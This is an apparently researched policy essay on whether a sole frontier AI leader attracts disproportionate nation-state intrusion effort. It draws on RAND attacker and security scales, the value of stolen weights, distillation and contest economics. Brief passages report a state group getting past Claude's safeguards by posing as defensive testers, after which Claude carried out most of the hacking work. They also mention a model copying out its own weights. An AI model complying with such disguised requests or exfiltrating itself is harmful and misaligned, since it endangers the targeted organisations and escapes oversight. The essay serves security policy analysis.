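# Whether a sole frontier AI leader draws disproportionate nation-state intrusion effort

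## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models in the world. The field calls them frontier developers: companies or projects whose best models are at or near the highest capability that exists. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want those models. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts and concluded that the developers face threats from states which no single company can handle alone. (Some of the paper's authors sell AI security services, which they disclose.)

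One argument holds that the danger of state intrusion depends on how AI developers compare with each other. If one company has models that nobody else can match, it will become the top target for foreign intelligence services and will have to improve its defences faster than the attackers' budget grows. A single theft matters less when several companies are level, and each is under slightly less pressure. The argument sounds plausible and bears on whether a country should want one leading AI project or several, but it combines several claims that may not all be true.

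### What there is to steal

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, and these numbers are the model weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

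All that expense produces a set of files. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, the files for the largest models already ran to terabytes that year. They would fit on a few hard drives, but their size makes a secret transfer easier to notice.

Stealing a model's weights means copying them, so the owner can go on running and selling the model without any sign that a second copy exists. The owner does lose exclusivity, which is a heavier loss for a company with something nobody else has than for one whose rivals already sell the equivalent. The argument about sole leaders starts from this difference. The owner also cannot get the copy back. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies people have stored. They add that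 stolen weights would pose similar risks, since the thief could remove the safeguards and would have no reputation or customers to worry about.

To run the model, the thief still needs its architecture and computing power, according to RAND. The thief might infer the architecture from the weights. RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. That cost is negligible for one user but becomes substantial for a state that wants to use a frontier model across its ministries and laboratories. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends installations of 64 or more AI chips for its open-weight model Kimi K3. A state without the chips gains much less from a theft than a state that has them.

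Developers also hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training better models with the same computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 study, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas a thief with a stolen training method still needs the chips, data and engineers to train one, but can use the method in every model it trains from then on.

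Weights and secrets are also stolen in different ways. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and its researchers' memories. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that some of the most important ideas in the field could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They rated human intelligence (recruiting, bribing or chatting with staff) as the most serious threat to secrets.

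Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which copies some of the stronger model's ability without a break-in or access to its weights. The technique is common and legitimate, but its use on other companies' models against their terms is disputed. The fullest official account of that use is a joint advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026. It accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The alleged targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which would mean the companies were drawing on four developers at once.

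Distillation complicates the argument about sole leaders in two ways. First, it lowers the net gain from theft, which is what a thief obtains beyond what it already has, could soon build or could get more cheaply elsewhere. A state whose companies can imitate much of a model through paid accounts has less need to steal it. Second, distillation makes counts of attacks harder to interpret. RAND's 2024 study lists it among 38 routes to a model, so a tally that follows RAND's list will include millions of questions typed into a chatbot service. Intrusion effort, the quantity at issue in the argument, covers only the people, money, time and scarce tools that a state spends to get into an organisation by hacking, recruiting insiders or entering physically.

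### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

The most widely used unit for comparing efforts comes from the same 2024 study. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources behind them.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited expertise | several days | $1,000 | hobbyist hackers |
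| OC2 | 1 capable professional | several weeks | $10,000 | professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | several months | $1 million | crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | a year | $10 million | standard operations of leading state services |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | the few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

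The figures are rough upper limits. An OC4 operation is at most about as capable as a hundred people working for a year, and RAND stresses that the classes are thresholds along a continuum. Insiders don't fit these figures well. A disgruntled researcher has far less than $1 million but already has access, and RAND places such people in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar investment.

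OC4 and OC5 in the table differ in the priority a state gives the target, not in who the attacker is. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful of operations they care about most. The same state runs both, with the same hackers and agents. A developer can therefore go from facing OC4 to facing OC5 when a state makes it a higher priority, even if no foreign service has acquired a new capability.

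Such lists are short because even a rich state can commit this much effort to only a few targets, and the resources it uses on one are unavailable for others. At the ceiling prices, one OC5 operation costs $1 billion, as much as a hundred OC4 operations. For comparison, RAND cites an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea's entire investment in cyber operations.

RAND's experts also estimated how much the extra priority improves an attack's chance of success, scoring each route of attack from 1 to 5 against an ordinary technology company. For most software-based routes, a standard state operation already scored 4 or 5, so extra priority could add little. Scores rose most between OC4 and OC5 for getting an agent hired, putting pressure on the organisation from outside, evading physical access controls, and reaching networks with no outside connection. These scores are a rough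 centre of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower classes. If the scores are even approximately right, the extra effort against a developer that a state makes a top priority will come largely through spies and physical operations, which malware researchers are poorly placed to count.

Anthropic's safety policy also distinguishes state attackers by how much effort they put into targeting the particular company. One of its security standards should stop state programmes, but only those that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

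RAND matches each class of attacker to a security level, from SL1 to SL5. An SL3 system can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system can probably stop most standard state operations. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. Its example designs have two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, where the weights also sit on a completely isolated network except when in production use. RAND (2024) judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3 in December 2026.

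The experts RAND consulted disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, no amount of spending would adequately protect a sole leader that draws top-priority attention.

### Three claims in one

The argument needs two more terms. A sole leader is a developer whose best model is clearly more capable than any other, in general or in one field that matters to states. Near-peers are developers whose best models are similar enough to substitute for one another for most purposes. With these terms, the argument divides into three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

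Claim (a) is that a sole leader receives more state effort than any other developer, and more than it would receive if it had equals. "Disproportionate" has to mean both. Suppose a foreign service has twelve teams to assign to four AI developers. When the four are level, it assigns three teams to each. Then one developer pulls ahead, and the service assigns six teams to it and two to each of the others. The leader now gets three times as much attention as any rival and twice as much as it got before, so both parts of the claim hold. But suppose the same developer had six teams on it all along, because it is the biggest, has the most government customers or runs the most exposed network. It is still the most heavily attacked developer, but not because of its lead. The argument therefore depends on the second comparison, which is harder to make because it requires knowing how much effort the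 leader would receive if it had equals.

Some people may read "disproportionate" as a stronger claim, that effort rises by more than the size of the lead would justify, so that a slightly better model draws many times the attention. That could happen, since a state's top tier has few places. But (a) can be true without this further claim about the shape of the relationship.

Claim (b) is that this effort grows faster than the leader's security can. In its favour, RAND points out that states reuse their tools and infrastructure many times, so one more operation costs far less than starting from nothing. An intelligence service can also decide to reassign people to a new target, while a developer that wants to reach SL5 has to rebuild data centres and change how its staff work, and some of that takes years. Still, top-priority operations also take years, and a sole leader may have more money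 and more government help than its rivals. In that case, (a) could be true and (b) false, because the leader is the favourite target but its security keeps up. Conversely, every frontier developer, leading or not, may be falling behind the attackers, in which case security is failing for reasons unrelated to who is ahead.

Claim (c) is that near-peers are safer because no single theft is decisive. "Safer" could refer to each company's risk of theft or to the risk that at least one company is robbed, and one risk can fall while the other rises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sole leader has a 25 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, while four near-peers would each have an independent 10 percent chance. Each near-peer is less likely to lose its weights than the leader, but the chance that at least one of the four does is about 34 percent, and a thief who regards them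 as interchangeable needs only one. How much this higher overall risk matters depends on how much a thief still gains by stealing from one of several equals.

### Why effort is hard to observe

In principle, one could settle (a) by looking up how much each state spends on intrusions against each developer, but nobody outside the intelligence services can do that. *The Cyber Arms Watch*, a survey of national capabilities, notes that "relatively little is publicly known" about what states can do offensively, let alone how they divide their effort among targets.

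The incidents outsiders see are a poor guide to intrusion effort because successful operations are the most likely to stay hidden. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND concluded that counting only detected operations will systematically underestimate the advanced ones. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but we would expect the same finding whether nobody had stolen any or somebody had done so skillfully enough to stay hidden.

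Failed attempts rarely become public either. A company that repels an intruder has little to gain from announcing it, and may not want to reveal how it detected the attempt. Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second among all priorities for AI security, which suggests that little is shared now.

The number of recorded attempts also depends on how well the defender detects them. Suppose two developers each face twenty intrusion attempts in a year. One has a strong security team and detects half of them, while the other detects a tenth. The record then shows ten attempts against the first and two against the second, so the better-defended company looks like the preferred target even though the effort was equal. Since a sole leader may well have the most money for detection, this error can produce the pattern that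 (a) predicts. The opposite error is also possible: if the leader attracts the most careful operations, its record may show few attempts.

Even a known breach reveals little about the effort behind it. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center on the sophistication of cyber operations points out that some targets are so vulnerable that attackers can get in without sophisticated means. A cheap break-in at a careless near-peer and a $1 billion operation against a well-guarded leader may each appear as one line in the public record.

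Intrusion effort can't be measured directly, so the case depends on several kinds of indirect evidence. Formal reasoning about the value of a stolen model, and about how attackers and defenders divide their budgets, can show which assumptions lead to the three claims, but not whether any intelligence service thinks that way. Expert judgement and scenarios, which come partly from people who have seen classified material, can show what informed people expect, but those expectations may all go back to the same few arguments. The history of espionage against other leading technologies has the great advantage that archives eventually open, so historians sometimes know what a state spent and why. However, it is unclear how far findings about bombs or jet engines apply to a model stored as a file.

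Records of attacks on AI developers are the most direct evidence of who has been targeted, but they have all the distortions just described. The second half of (a) requires a before-and-after comparison. The 2026 episode around Anthropic's model Mythos allows something closer to that, but it is a single case. Assessments of the leading developers' defences are mainly relevant to (b), because they show how strong security is and how quickly it has been changing.

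## Theory: what a stolen model is worth to a state

Outsiders can't see how much effort a state puts into intrusion, but they can reason about what it would gain. An intelligence service is unlikely to commit hundreds of people to stealing a model that would change little for its own country, even if the model's owner is far ahead of its competitors.

### Reasons to steal a model

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Banerjee, lists motives for all kinds of thieves, from ideologues who would publish a model to a model that copies its own weights out. Because the post is short and Banerjee calls it hastily written, the motives that apply to states need some testing.

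One motive is to use a model with its safeguards removed. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance and weapons development as possible uses. However, a state can sometimes get round the safeguards of a model it rents. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators did not have Claude's weights, but they got round its safeguards by presenting the work as defensive security testing. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Stealing the weights would mainly give a state secrecy, because the developer could not read its requests or close its account.

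Another government can't switch off a stolen copy either. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Any state that builds its cyber defence around a rented American model now has reason to consider security of supply, though Banerjee does not list it as a motive for theft.

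Faster AI research could be worth much more. Banerjee thinks a thief would learn little from the weights alone about how to train the next model, since they reveal not much more than the architecture. (A model trained on the developer's internal documents would be an exception, because the thief could question it about them.) Using the stolen model as a researcher would help more. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast, which a lagging country could steal and use to overtake the leader.

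That example depends on early access, because developers use their best models internally before selling them. scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Banerjee suspects that an unreleased model may not be worth much to a thief if it doesn't speed up research. That seems too dismissive if the model is good at finding software flaws, since an intelligence service would value having it six weeks before defenders did.

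Banerjee's list omits the most traditional aim of espionage, learning what a rival can do. A defence ministry would want to know how capable the other side's models are and where they fail. It needs only enough chips to test a copy, and the developer's internal test reports might do almost as well. Unlike the other motives, this one remains even when a model of similar quality is freely available. Knowing one developer's model reveals little about another's, so a second theft keeps much of its value. Also unlike the others, this motive applies to a state that is ahead. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes strong Chinese models coming from a hedge fund's side project and a food-delivery company, and says they often surprise even seasoned China watchers. American agencies would gain little capability by copying those models, but they have good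 reason to want to be surprised less often.

Money is the least important part of what a stolen model is worth to a state. Banerjee thinks a thief couldn't profit from selling access to the public, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. Another state might pay $100 million or more for the weights, though Banerjee doubts they would have much market value. Even $100 million would cover only a tenth of the $1 billion that RAND gives as the maximum budget for a top-priority operation.

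### Reasons to leave it alone

Lack of computing power is one deterrent. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, so most other states could run a stolen frontier model only on a small scale. That may be enough for an intelligence service with a few hundred analysts, but it won't support a whole economy.

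China has chips, though the United States is trying to limit its access to them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, that restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule could make a stolen model less valuable to China, because China would have fewer chips to run it on, or more valuable, because China would have fewer chips to train its own and the stolen model is already trained.

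The threat of diplomatic harm deters a state only from using a stolen model openly. Banerjee thinks a government would be unlikely to publish a stolen American model because exposure would harm it diplomatically. The owner could probably recognise a copy in public use, for instance by training the model beforehand to give a hidden response to a secret phrase. An intelligence service that keeps the model on its own machines runs much less risk of being found out.

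The need for secrecy limits what the state can do with the model. In written testimony for a US House committee hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare, research and government services rather than to build artificial general intelligence. A model that must stay secret is of little use for that. Chan added that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defence, so they may value a stolen model more than the economic ministries do.

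A thief that is discovered would also lose its access, so it would keep what it had copied but couldn't copy the next model. Because developers would tighten their security after a theft, Banerjee suggests that attackers might have only "one chance", while admitting that they may well have many. An intelligence service that has found a way in therefore has some reason to wait for a better model, particularly at a sole leader, where losing access means losing the only source.

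The most important reason for a state not to steal a model is that a free one may be nearly as good. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single measure of ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Any state with enough chips can download and run the open models, so it need not be further behind than that. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so a state with no AI industry starts from nearly the same place as China.

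Distillation is another cheap alternative to stealing a model. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that it could undercut American limits on chip sales, because it lets Chinese developers build on their American rivals' abilities. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through means including espionage, smuggled chips and distillation. They single out distillation as plausibly significant and relatively fixable.

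American developers have started to guard against distillation. One of The Business Times' sources said that better safeguards had partly caused the Chinese developer Z.AI to delay its next flagship model. But these safeguards also make a break-in more valuable, because they leave a would-be thief with fewer cheap ways to catch up.

### Net gain and four cases

The net gain from a theft is the capability of the stolen model minus the best capability the thief could reach without stealing. If the thief could do as well or better without stealing, the gain is zero. Months are a convenient unit for this difference.

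However, scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure a gap in months: backward-looking (how long ago the leader had what the follower has now) and forward-looking (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level). The two are equal only if both sides progress at the same speed. The forward-looking gap is the relevant one for a thief because it is the time the theft saves.

Each lead in the table below is the number of months by which a developer's model is ahead of the best model the thief could otherwise have. All the numbers are illustrative.

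| Case | Leads over the thief, in months | Gain from the best single theft | Added by a second theft | Leader's margin over the next-best target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lone leader | 12, with the rest at 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 2. Level leaders in one country | 12, 12 and 12 | 12 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 3. Thief close behind | 2, for one leader or several | 2 | almost 0 | at most 2 |
| 4. Leader and runner-up | 12 and 9 | 12 | 0 | 3 |

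When the other developers are level with the thieving state's own, the state can gain only by stealing from the lone leader. Breaking into the others would bring nothing new, even if it were easy. Of the four cases, this one most strongly supports the claim that a sole leader draws disproportionate effort.

When three developers are tied for the lead, a state that steals a model from any one of them gains the same 12 months it would gain by stealing from a sole leader. Its best model then matches the leaders', so it would gain almost nothing by stealing from the other two. Before that first theft, it has no reason to prefer one of the three except that one may be easier to get into.

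If a state's own developers are only two months behind, stealing the leading model saves it two months, whether there is one leader or five. That gain would hardly justify a year-long operation unless the state also wants to know what its rival can do.

The last case is probably the closest to an ordinary market. Stealing the leader's model gains a state 12 months and stealing the runner-up's gains it 9, so the leader's model is worth only a third more. If an attempt on the leader has a 30 percent chance of success, it yields 3.6 months on average. An attempt on the runner-up yields the same with a 40 percent chance, so the runner-up becomes the better target if the chance is any higher.

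The size of the prize therefore depends on the thief's own distance from the frontier, while the number of equal developers determines where the effort goes. Adding a second and third developer at the top of the same country's industry spreads the attackers' attention but doesn't shrink what they can win. (How much an attacker would spend in each case, and how defenders would respond, also depends on how well extra spending works.)

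This result limits the claim that no single theft is decisive when developers are level. The claim holds if the thief's own companies are level with the leaders or close behind, but it fails if the leaders are three American companies a year ahead of the thief, because one theft then closes the whole gap.

The earlier comparison used invented odds of 25 percent a year for a theft from a sole leader and 34 percent for at least one theft from four near-peers. If all of them are 12 months ahead of the thief, the thief's expected gain from a first theft is 3 months with the sole leader and about 4.1 months with the near-peers. If the near-peers are only 2 months ahead, the expected gain from them drops to about 0.7 months. A small gap between the two countries reduces the damage far more than competition within one of them does.

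The table makes one simplification that favours the near-peers. A state that has already stolen one set of weights may gain almost nothing from a second, but it might gain a good deal from a second developer's algorithmic secrets, because developers find different methods and a thief can combine them. A state that stole from two equal developers could conceivably end up with better methods than either. The number of equal developers is therefore a better guide to the value of stealing weights than to the value of stealing methods.

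The lead of closed models also differs between fields, which a single number of months doesn't show. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports how Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 performed in British and American government tests of cyber ability in July 2026. It achieved the most severe kind of software compromise in none of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged twenty. In a simulated company network, it completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. (The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference.) For a state that mainly wants help with hacking, a stolen closed model would therefore be worth more than the general rankings suggest.

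### Why theft usually brings parity

A state that steals a copy of the leader's best model only catches up with the leader. The leader still has the model, knows how it works and is probably training the next one. To get ahead, the state would have to do something with the copy that the leader can't or won't do.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) offer a simple model that helps explain why the lead tends to return. They write performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer invests in computing power and f is how efficiently that money turns into performance. Efficiency improves over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such improvements produce an access effect, in which poorer developers reach old levels of performance, and a performance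 effect, in which every developer gets more from the same budget. The biggest investor also benefits from the performance effect, so it reaches new levels first and stays ahead unless performance hits a ceiling.

In these terms, stealing weights gives the thief one high value of p but leaves its i and f unchanged. Suppose a thief 12 months behind steals the leader's newest model and draws level that day. If the leader keeps advancing and the thief's own research continues as before, the thief will be three months behind after three months and 12 months behind again after a year. Stealing methods has a more lasting effect because it raises f. But the leader usually invests more and can keep finding new methods, so even this kind of theft narrows the gap without necessarily closing it.

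Greater computing power is one way a thief could gain an advantage over its victim. If two states have the same model, the one that can run ten times as many copies is stronger, and scaling01 makes a similar point about chips in a race or a war. For now this exception does not help China much, because the chip restrictions leave its developers short of computing power. It would apply if a state with abundant chips stole from a developer that had few.

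AI that speeds up AI research is another, though its advantage to a thief is easy to overstate. In Banerjee's example, the thief's research becomes five times as fast, but so does the owner's, and the owner has had the model for longer. The thief overtakes only if it has more chips or fewer scruples, or if the owner holds back. Owners do hold back somewhat. scaling01 thinks that American developers' more thorough safety testing could add a month to the real gap, and that legal uncertainty has led them to withhold their best models. tilmanr and Schaeffer consider a case where the United States holds back more, deliberately slowing its AI development while China does not. A stolen research model would be especially dangerous then, because the thief could run it at full speed while the owner waited.

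People still disagree about how near such acceleration is. Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, said in September 2026 that the measurements published by OpenAI and Anthropic were not very strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent, though he found it striking that OpenAI's researchers had been doubling their spending on its coding agent every month (Lambert, 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). By 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer were pointing to newer evidence that timelines may be shorter than people had thought. If they are right, the months in the four cases will soon understate what a theft is worth.

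A state can gain a great deal just by drawing level with a rival. Pilz and colleagues point out that in zero-sum competition a small relative advantage may bring outsized rewards. Their examples, such as trading and law, are commercial, but the reasoning also applies to cyber conflict. A theft that removes such an advantage deprives the leader of those rewards, even if the thief never gets ahead.

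### How long the prize lasts

A stolen model loses value as the thief's own developers catch up with it. If the model is 12 months ahead of anything else the thief has on the first day, it is six months ahead after half a year and no better after a year. Adding up this advantage over the year gives half of 12 times 12, or 72. The same sum for a 2-month lead gives 2, so a lead six times as long provides 36 times the total advantage. This is only arithmetic and assumes steady progress, but it is one reason a state's interest in a leader might grow faster than the lead itself.

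Slow operations therefore gain less. Suppose an intelligence service needs eight months to steal a model with a 12-month lead. Only four months of the lead are left when it succeeds, and the total advantage falls from 72 to 8, a loss of almost nine-tenths. If the lead was two months, the model is obsolete for the thief well before the operation finishes. The top-priority operations on RAND's scale can take years, so they make little sense against any single model whose lead lasts for months.

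A patient intelligence service, however, would recruit an employee or hide in the network, then take whatever model was newest when the opportunity came, rather than aim at a single model from the start. The delay would then matter much less, provided the chosen company was still at the front when the service stole the model.

Which developers will lead is hard to predict. In the seven weeks before 17 July 2026, by scaling01's dates, Anthropic released two flagship models, and OpenAI and Moonshot released one each. That month scaling01 placed Google behind the leading Chinese developers on one index, but by late November Gul counted it among the three companies contesting the frontier. An intelligence service that chose its long-term targets by the July rankings might have passed over Google.

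Short leads should therefore push states to infiltrate several companies that are likely to stay near the front for years. Such companies are fairly easy to identify because, according to Pilz and colleagues, the biggest investors in computing power have tended to increase their spending faster than everyone else. A company of that size would attract long-term attention whether or not it was ahead in a given month. This weakens the connection between leading and being targeted, unless the lead is long or the leader has something a state needs immediately.

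### The gaps in late 2026

The leading American developers are close to each other. Gul calls the frontier largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In July, scaling01 found that OpenAI and Anthropic were on practically the same trajectory on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The two differed more on Epoch's index, where Anthropic gained about 18 points a year (25 if the calculation includes Mythos Preview) and OpenAI gained 14.

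Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary much more. Before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 then beat the best released American models in one test of front-end coding. In May, The Decoder reported that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening.

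| Comparison | How measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best American models, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | Epoch index, backward-looking | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, May 2026 (CAISI, in The Decoder) | tests in five fields, backward-looking | about 8 |
| Kimi K3 and American models, July 2026 (scaling01) | Artificial Analysis index, backward-looking | 1.2 to 1.6 |
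| Kimi K3 and American models, July 2026 (scaling01) | Epoch index, backward-looking | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Moonshot and Z.AI to reach the level of Mythos Preview (scaling01) | Epoch index, forward-looking, counted from April 2026 | 8.6 to 8.8, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 |

The three estimates by scaling01 come from the same article but differ by a factor of about six. This is partly because Artificial Analysis heavily weights coding and agent tasks, where Kimi K3 is strong, while Epoch's index accounts for how hard each test is. scaling01 prefers Epoch's index but considers even its figures too low because they leave out model size and the cost of running a model. The forward-looking estimate is closest to the net gain defined above, but it extrapolates from uncertain trends and predates the release of GPT-6.

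Reports from the autumn differ on whether China is closing the AI gap with the US. In September, a China specialist quoted in Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) called the gap "narrow and fragile". In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure compares performance, and a small difference in test scores can correspond to many months of work. By late November, reports were less favourable to China. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gave a projected gap of up to nine months. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad.

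For China as the thief, the current situation most resembles the case of level leaders in one country. Two or three American companies each offer roughly the same gain, probably closer to eight or nine months than to 12, and one successful theft would capture most of it. In the spring, when Anthropic had Mythos and nobody else had an equal, the situation was closer to the case of a leader with a runner-up. Only the Artificial Analysis figures and the 3 percent figure suggest that China is so close behind that a theft would hardly matter. If the new restrictions slow Chinese developers as much as Moonshot expects, China will gain more by stealing from any of the American companies, even if none of them pulls ahead of the others.

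## Theory: how attack and defence budgets respond to a bigger prize

A model that nobody else can match is worth more to a thief, but its owner also has more to lose, and so more reason to pay for security. Claim (b), that the effort against a sole leader grows faster than its defences can, therefore depends on which side responds more strongly to the bigger prize. A standard economic model of this is the Tullock contest, which Gordon Tullock described in 1980 in a study of how interest groups compete for favours. Rivals spend money to win a prize, nobody gets the money back, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

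### Two budgets and one prize

Suppose a state spends *a* on stealing a model and the developer spends *d* on stopping it. The theft succeeds with probability *a*/(*a*+*d*), so if the state spends $3 billion and the developer spends $1 billion, the state has a 75 percent chance of success. Let *A* be what the model is worth to the state, and *D* what the developer would lose if it were stolen. The state chooses *a* to maximise its expected gain minus its spending, *A* × *a*/(*a*+*d*) − *a*. The developer chooses *d* to minimise its expected loss plus its spending, *D* × *a*/(*a*+*d*) + *d*.

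Each side keeps spending until one more dollar improves its position by exactly one dollar. An extra dollar of attack raises the chance of theft by d/(a+d)², so the state stops where A × d/(a+d)² = 1. An extra dollar of defence lowers the chance by a/(a+d)², so the developer stops where D × a/(a+d)² = 1. Both expressions equal 1, so A × d = D × a, which means that a/d = A/D. The two budgets have the same ratio as the two stakes. Putting a = d × A/D into the developer's condition and solving for d gives the full result:

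- attack spending: a = A²D/(A+D)²
- defence spending: d = AD²/(A+D)²
- chance of theft: A/(A+D)

*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) solves the contest for any number of players with different costs of effort. For two players with equal costs, the solution reduces to these formulas.

The three cases below use invented stakes, in billions of dollars.

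| Attacker's stake (A) | Developer's stake (D) | Attack spending (a) | Defence spending (d) | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 50% |

When only the attacker's stake triples, attack spending more than doubles and the developer cuts its own budget by a quarter, because defence has become a worse investment. Against an attack budget of $2.25 billion, the last dollar of a $1 billion defence would save the developer only about 85 cents. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013), a survey of unequal contests, similarly reports that a party that will probably lose tends to give up and reduce its effort.

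Tripling the developer's stake as well brings the odds back to 50 percent, although the attacker now spends even more. This follows a general rule in Nti's *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*. Raising the stronger side's stake increases its effort and reduces the weaker side's, whereas raising the weaker side's stake makes both try harder. An outsider who saw only the attack budget would think the developer's position had worsened when it had improved.

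The risk to the defender therefore comes from a gap between what the attacker would gain and what the defender would lose, not from a bigger prize alone. Claim (b) holds in this contest only if a lead raises the attacker's stake proportionally more than the developer's.

A sole leader has more to lose from theft than a company with equally advanced rivals, because theft could end its exclusivity. But a state that is far behind gains as much from stealing either company's model. The case where the attacker's stake is $12 billion and the defender's is $4 billion may therefore describe one of several equally advanced companies better than it describes a sole leader. The attacker is unlikely to spend $2.25 billion on each of those companies, but it can target whichever has spent the least on security.

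### Whose loss counts

If a foreign army uses a stolen model to plan operations or hack hospitals, people outside the company that built it bear most of the damage. Economists call such harms externalities, and companies that ignore them spend too little on security. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a University of Maryland report, has one article on the size of this shortfall and another on what governments can do about it.

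Suppose that in this contest a theft would cost the country $12 billion, of which the company would bear $4 billion. If the company considers only its own loss, it spends $750 million on defence, the chance of theft is 75 percent, and the country's expected loss is $9 billion. If the company defended the model as though the entire loss were its own, it would spend $2.25 billion more and the country's expected loss would fall by $3 billion, a net gain to the country of $750 million. But the company's own costs, including its expected loss, would rise from $3.75 billion to $5 billion, so it has no commercial reason to spend the extra money.

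The gap between the attacker's gain and the developer's loss may be widest for the kind of theft that intelligence services would prefer. A service that keeps a stolen model on its own machines takes no customers from the developer, which may never notice the theft. A stolen training method that helps a foreign competitor sell cheaper models would hurt the developer much more.

Higher revenue narrows the gap if a theft would put that revenue at risk. Losing investors may matter more than losing customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes the leading AI companies as commercially fragile, with borrowing far ahead of earnings, and heavily dependent on market confidence. Such a company has more at stake because it could lose its funding after a publicised theft, but it may also struggle to pay for security that brings in no sales.

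Legal liability would narrow the gap more directly by making the developer pay for harm that others do with its stolen model. Its effect is limited, though, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Someone would also have to trace the harm back to the theft, which is difficult if the thief is a foreign government that denies involvement.

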